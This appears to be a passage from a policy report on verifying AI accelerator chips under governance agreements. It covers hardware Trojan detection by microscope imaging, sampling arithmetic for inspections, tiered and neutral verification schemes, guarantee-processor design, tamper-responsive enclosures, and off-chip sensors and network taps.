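The researchers could not alter chips that already existed, so they altered the layouts instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctoral research, changed the files afterwards. He made ten changes per chip, or 40 among about 3.4 million standard cells. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were:

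1. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells.
2. They took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope.
3. Software lined up the images with the layout file and cut out a picture of every cell.
4. Where the layout showed only filler, the software looked for signs of a working cell. Everywhere else, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same type and flagged any that looked different.

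| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, where the layout showed one type of cell and the chip contained another. They also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row. The researchers expected a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software to improve these results.

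Better software alone helped a lot. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026, averaging many copies of each cell to get a cleaner reference. They missed none of the changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. This test was easier than the first because the answers were already known. Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look alike in images of this kind. They recommend that designers of high-security chips avoid such cells, which should have little effect on size or speed.

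Microscope imaging destroys the chip, requires expensive equipment and becomes slower as features shrink. At the pace of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about three and a half years for a chip the size of an H100 (roughly 800 square millimetres), and the H100 itself would take longer because its features are much smaller. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but so far they either need a particle accelerator or can't show enough detail. No known public study has compared a leading AI accelerator with its layout.

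Both studies also assume that the layout file is clean and that only the factory or the transport could have introduced a change. A regulator who trusts the designer can accept this, but a foreign buyer who suspects the designer would first need the layout and an equivalence check from the published source to it. Sharing the layout may be awkward even for an open guarantee processor, because the layout includes cell designs that belong to the factory. Puschner and colleagues released only a reduced version of theirs.

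The studies also do not cover a factory that is free to do anything. Dorschel and colleagues consider only attacks that replace one standard cell with another, and they write that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits.

### Electrical fingerprints and functional tests

Two other kinds of inspection leave the chip in working order. The first measures its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and compares them with those of a chip known to be unaltered. Extra circuitry uses power, so a large enough addition should be detectable.

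Sisejkovic and colleagues describe two problems with this method. Natural variation between chips, even those from the same wafer, can hide a small difference. The method also needs a clean chip for comparison, and often none is available. A laboratory could confirm that a sample is clean by fully reverse engineering it, but this destroys the sample. It would have to measure several chips first, take some of them apart, and assume that the remaining ones match.

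The size of the chip also affects what such measurements can detect. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), they could typically detect changes as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. Measurements have probably improved since then, but even a ten-thousandth of an H100 is 8 million transistors, the equivalent of 200 of Petrie's security blocks. The method looks far more promising for a small, separate guarantee processor than for the accelerator that processor monitors.

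Functional testing means giving the chip inputs and checking its outputs. Factories already test every chip, mainly for defects such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Nobody can try every sequence of inputs, so a test reveals a malicious change only if its inputs happen to trigger the change. Tests also miss accidental defects. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) states that, across all types of computing chip in data centres, at least ten times as many defective chips get past manufacturing tests as the industry's targets allow. If tests miss that many faults that nobody tried to hide, passing them is weak evidence that a chip has no deliberate ones. An accidental defect in the access-control logic could also make the chip violate a property that was proved of its design.

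### How many chips to inspect

Because imaging destroys chips, an outside party can inspect only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction *p* of a large shipment, and an inspector picks *n* chips at random and examines each one perfectly. Any one chip is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

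> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are altered, 59 inspections bring this just above 95%. The table shows the number needed for other fractions.

| Fraction altered | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small fractions, the number of inspections needed is about three divided by *p*. It hardly depends on the size of the shipment, so 299 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000. If none of the inspected chips has been altered, the inspector can conclude that probably fewer than 1% of the chips in the shipment were, but not that the whole shipment is clean.

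The fraction of altered chips that inspectors need to be able to detect depends on the rule being enforced. Training a large AI model in breach of an agreement takes thousands of altered chips, which may be a noticeable share of the total, but spying on a single data centre may take only one, which inspectors would not find by checking any realistic sample. If the change is in the masks, however, every chip made from them has it, so one good inspection is enough to find it.

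Published inspection results fall far short of perfect detection. Suppose an inspector has a 70% chance of detecting the change in an altered chip, which is roughly what Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nm. The effective fraction falls from *p* to 0.7*p*, and an inspector looking for alterations in 1% of chips needs to examine 427 chips instead of 299. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are random. If a particular change isn't visible in the images, the inspector will miss it on every chip, and a larger sample won't help. At 360 false alarms per chip, inspecting 299 chips would also produce more than 100,000 false alarms to investigate.

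The sample must also be random, so the outside party has to choose the chips and must be able to choose any of them. A maker that supplies its own samples could supply only good ones. A regulator can't sample smuggled chips, because it doesn't know where they are.

At three and a half years each, 299 chips the size of an H100 would take about a thousand years of microscope time. Ten microscopes could finish 299 chips like the 40 nm one in the test, which has an area of about one square millimetre, in a little over two months. A complete guarantee processor would probably be larger than the test chip, but the difference in time is a strong reason to put the enforcement logic on its own small chip, made with an older process.

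### Tiered assurance and neutral verifiers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, reviews the threats from design through manufacturing and the existing countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, which agrees with the results above. Equivalence checking stops at the layout, imaging covers only samples, and electrical measurements miss small changes.

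One proposal is to combine several techniques and match the level of assurance to how critical a chip is, so that the most effort goes where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would carry out the verification, and methods of sharing data without exposing trade secrets would help overcome the industry's secrecy. Proponents hope that such arrangements could work across borders, even between rival governments.

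The United States already uses tiers for military hardware. In 2022, the NSA, its signals intelligence agency, published three levels of hardware assurance, based on how much a failure would harm the country and how important the component is to its system. In August 2026, it published two reports on custom chips, both listed in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, and the other recommends protections for the lowest assurance level. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* summarises both.

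This guidance doesn't transfer easily to AI accelerators. According to Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, the guidance mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon, and multi-chip packages and firmware are outside its primary scope. A data-centre accelerator combines its processor with stacks of memory in one package and depends heavily on firmware. A simple guarantee processor would fit the guidance better.

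The NSA's scheme also serves one government. It starts with suppliers that the Defense Department has accredited, and recommends further checks where those suppliers can't do all the work. A Chinese or Indian buyer would have little reason to accept an American accreditation, which is why Ilhan and colleagues' neutral verifiers matter. These verifiers would need the layout, access to the factory and the right to take chips at random.

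### Making the guarantee processor easier to check

Petrie and Aarne designed flexHEG with these problems in mind. They suggest three ways to gain confidence that nobody has put a backdoor into its guarantee processor.

The most direct way to check that manufactured chips match the verified design is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The sampling arithmetic then applies, and it helps that the chip is small and the reference design is public.

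Another option is to run some or all of the rule-checking logic on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that LeMay and Gunter used for their firewall. Anyone can audit the configuration that turns the FPGA into a guarantee processor. The FPGA still comes from a factory, but its structure is more regular than a custom chip's, which may make irregularities easier to spot. Its manufacturer also doesn't know what circuit the customer will load. Customers can load different versions of the same logic, which Petrie and Aarne say would make many Trojans impractical.

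The last option is to buy guarantee processors from different manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare their answers. With three processors, two can outvote the third. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a Trojan, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do, and could therefore corrupt the vote, is about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with a single processor. If the manufacturers colluded, or all copied the same faulty design, the chances would no longer be independent and the benefit could disappear. The circuit that counts the votes also needs checking. Petrie and Aarne add that one compromised processor might be used to sabotage the accelerator.

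How the guarantee processor is attached also affects what has to be checked. If it is part of the accelerator's own silicon, the same masks print both, so nobody can divert accelerators before they have one. If it is a separate device, a different company can make it, perhaps one chosen by the outside party, but someone then has to confirm that every accelerator has one and that it stays connected.

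### Enclosures

All these checks cover the chip only as it was when someone examined it. Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure to cover the years that follow, and they distinguish two kinds of enclosure.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. It could be fairly simple, using seals and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Such an enclosure is enough if inspectors can visit and the aim is to verify what accelerators have done, because tampering with many of them would be hard to conceal.

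A tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator when its sensors detect tampering. The sensors might detect a break in a fine mesh in the walls by measuring its electrical properties, and a battery would keep them running when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne think promises about future use need this kind of enclosure, since a seal that only reveals tampering would not deter an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

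A third design falls between the two. It derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Damage to the walls destroys the key, and the device can then no longer sign attestations.

Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for cryptographic equipment for decades. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still think that a national government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a method that works on one accelerator after months in a laboratory would not help someone who needs to defeat the enclosures on ten thousand.

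Accelerators are also harder to enclose than cryptographic equipment. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but accelerators occasionally fail, and technicians could not open the enclosure to replace them. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

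### Relying less on the inspected party's chips

An outside party could avoid much of this work by trusting other hardware instead. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements on AI. Only one uses features built into the accelerators. Two use separate devices, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

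One of the separate devices is a network tap, which copies the data passing between accelerators so that a computer can compare it with what the owner has declared. The other is a set of sensors that measure quantities such as a data centre's power use. Inspectors would use these readings to estimate the total computation and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. They could check that the declarations are accurate by repeating parts of the work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard.

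This still requires trustworthy chips, but far fewer chips need to pass inspection. Both sides can vet the taps, sensors and trusted clusters before installing them. A power sensor can also use an old manufacturing process of the kind that Puschner and colleagues checked without missing anything. The accelerators can stay as they are, with their secret designs and undocumented registers.

The outside party gives up some precision in return. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because they are closest to the computation. A power meter cannot directly show which model a chip is training, so inspectors would have to infer it from declarations and repeated samples.

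It also gives up most of the enforcement, because a sensor can reveal that someone has broken a rule but can't stop an unlicensed chip. This may be acceptable or even preferable for a treaty, since Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also shut chips down. A foreign buyer would probably also be wary of such tools.

The greatest loss is reach, because taps and sensors work only in data centres that inspectors know about and can enter. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The system would not cover smuggled chips, although intelligence agencies might find the buildings that contain them.

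Much of the off-chip equipment also does not exist yet. Nobody has shown how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and the strongest taps would need new hardware next to the accelerators. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. They consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready, because a whistleblower programme needs no new technology.
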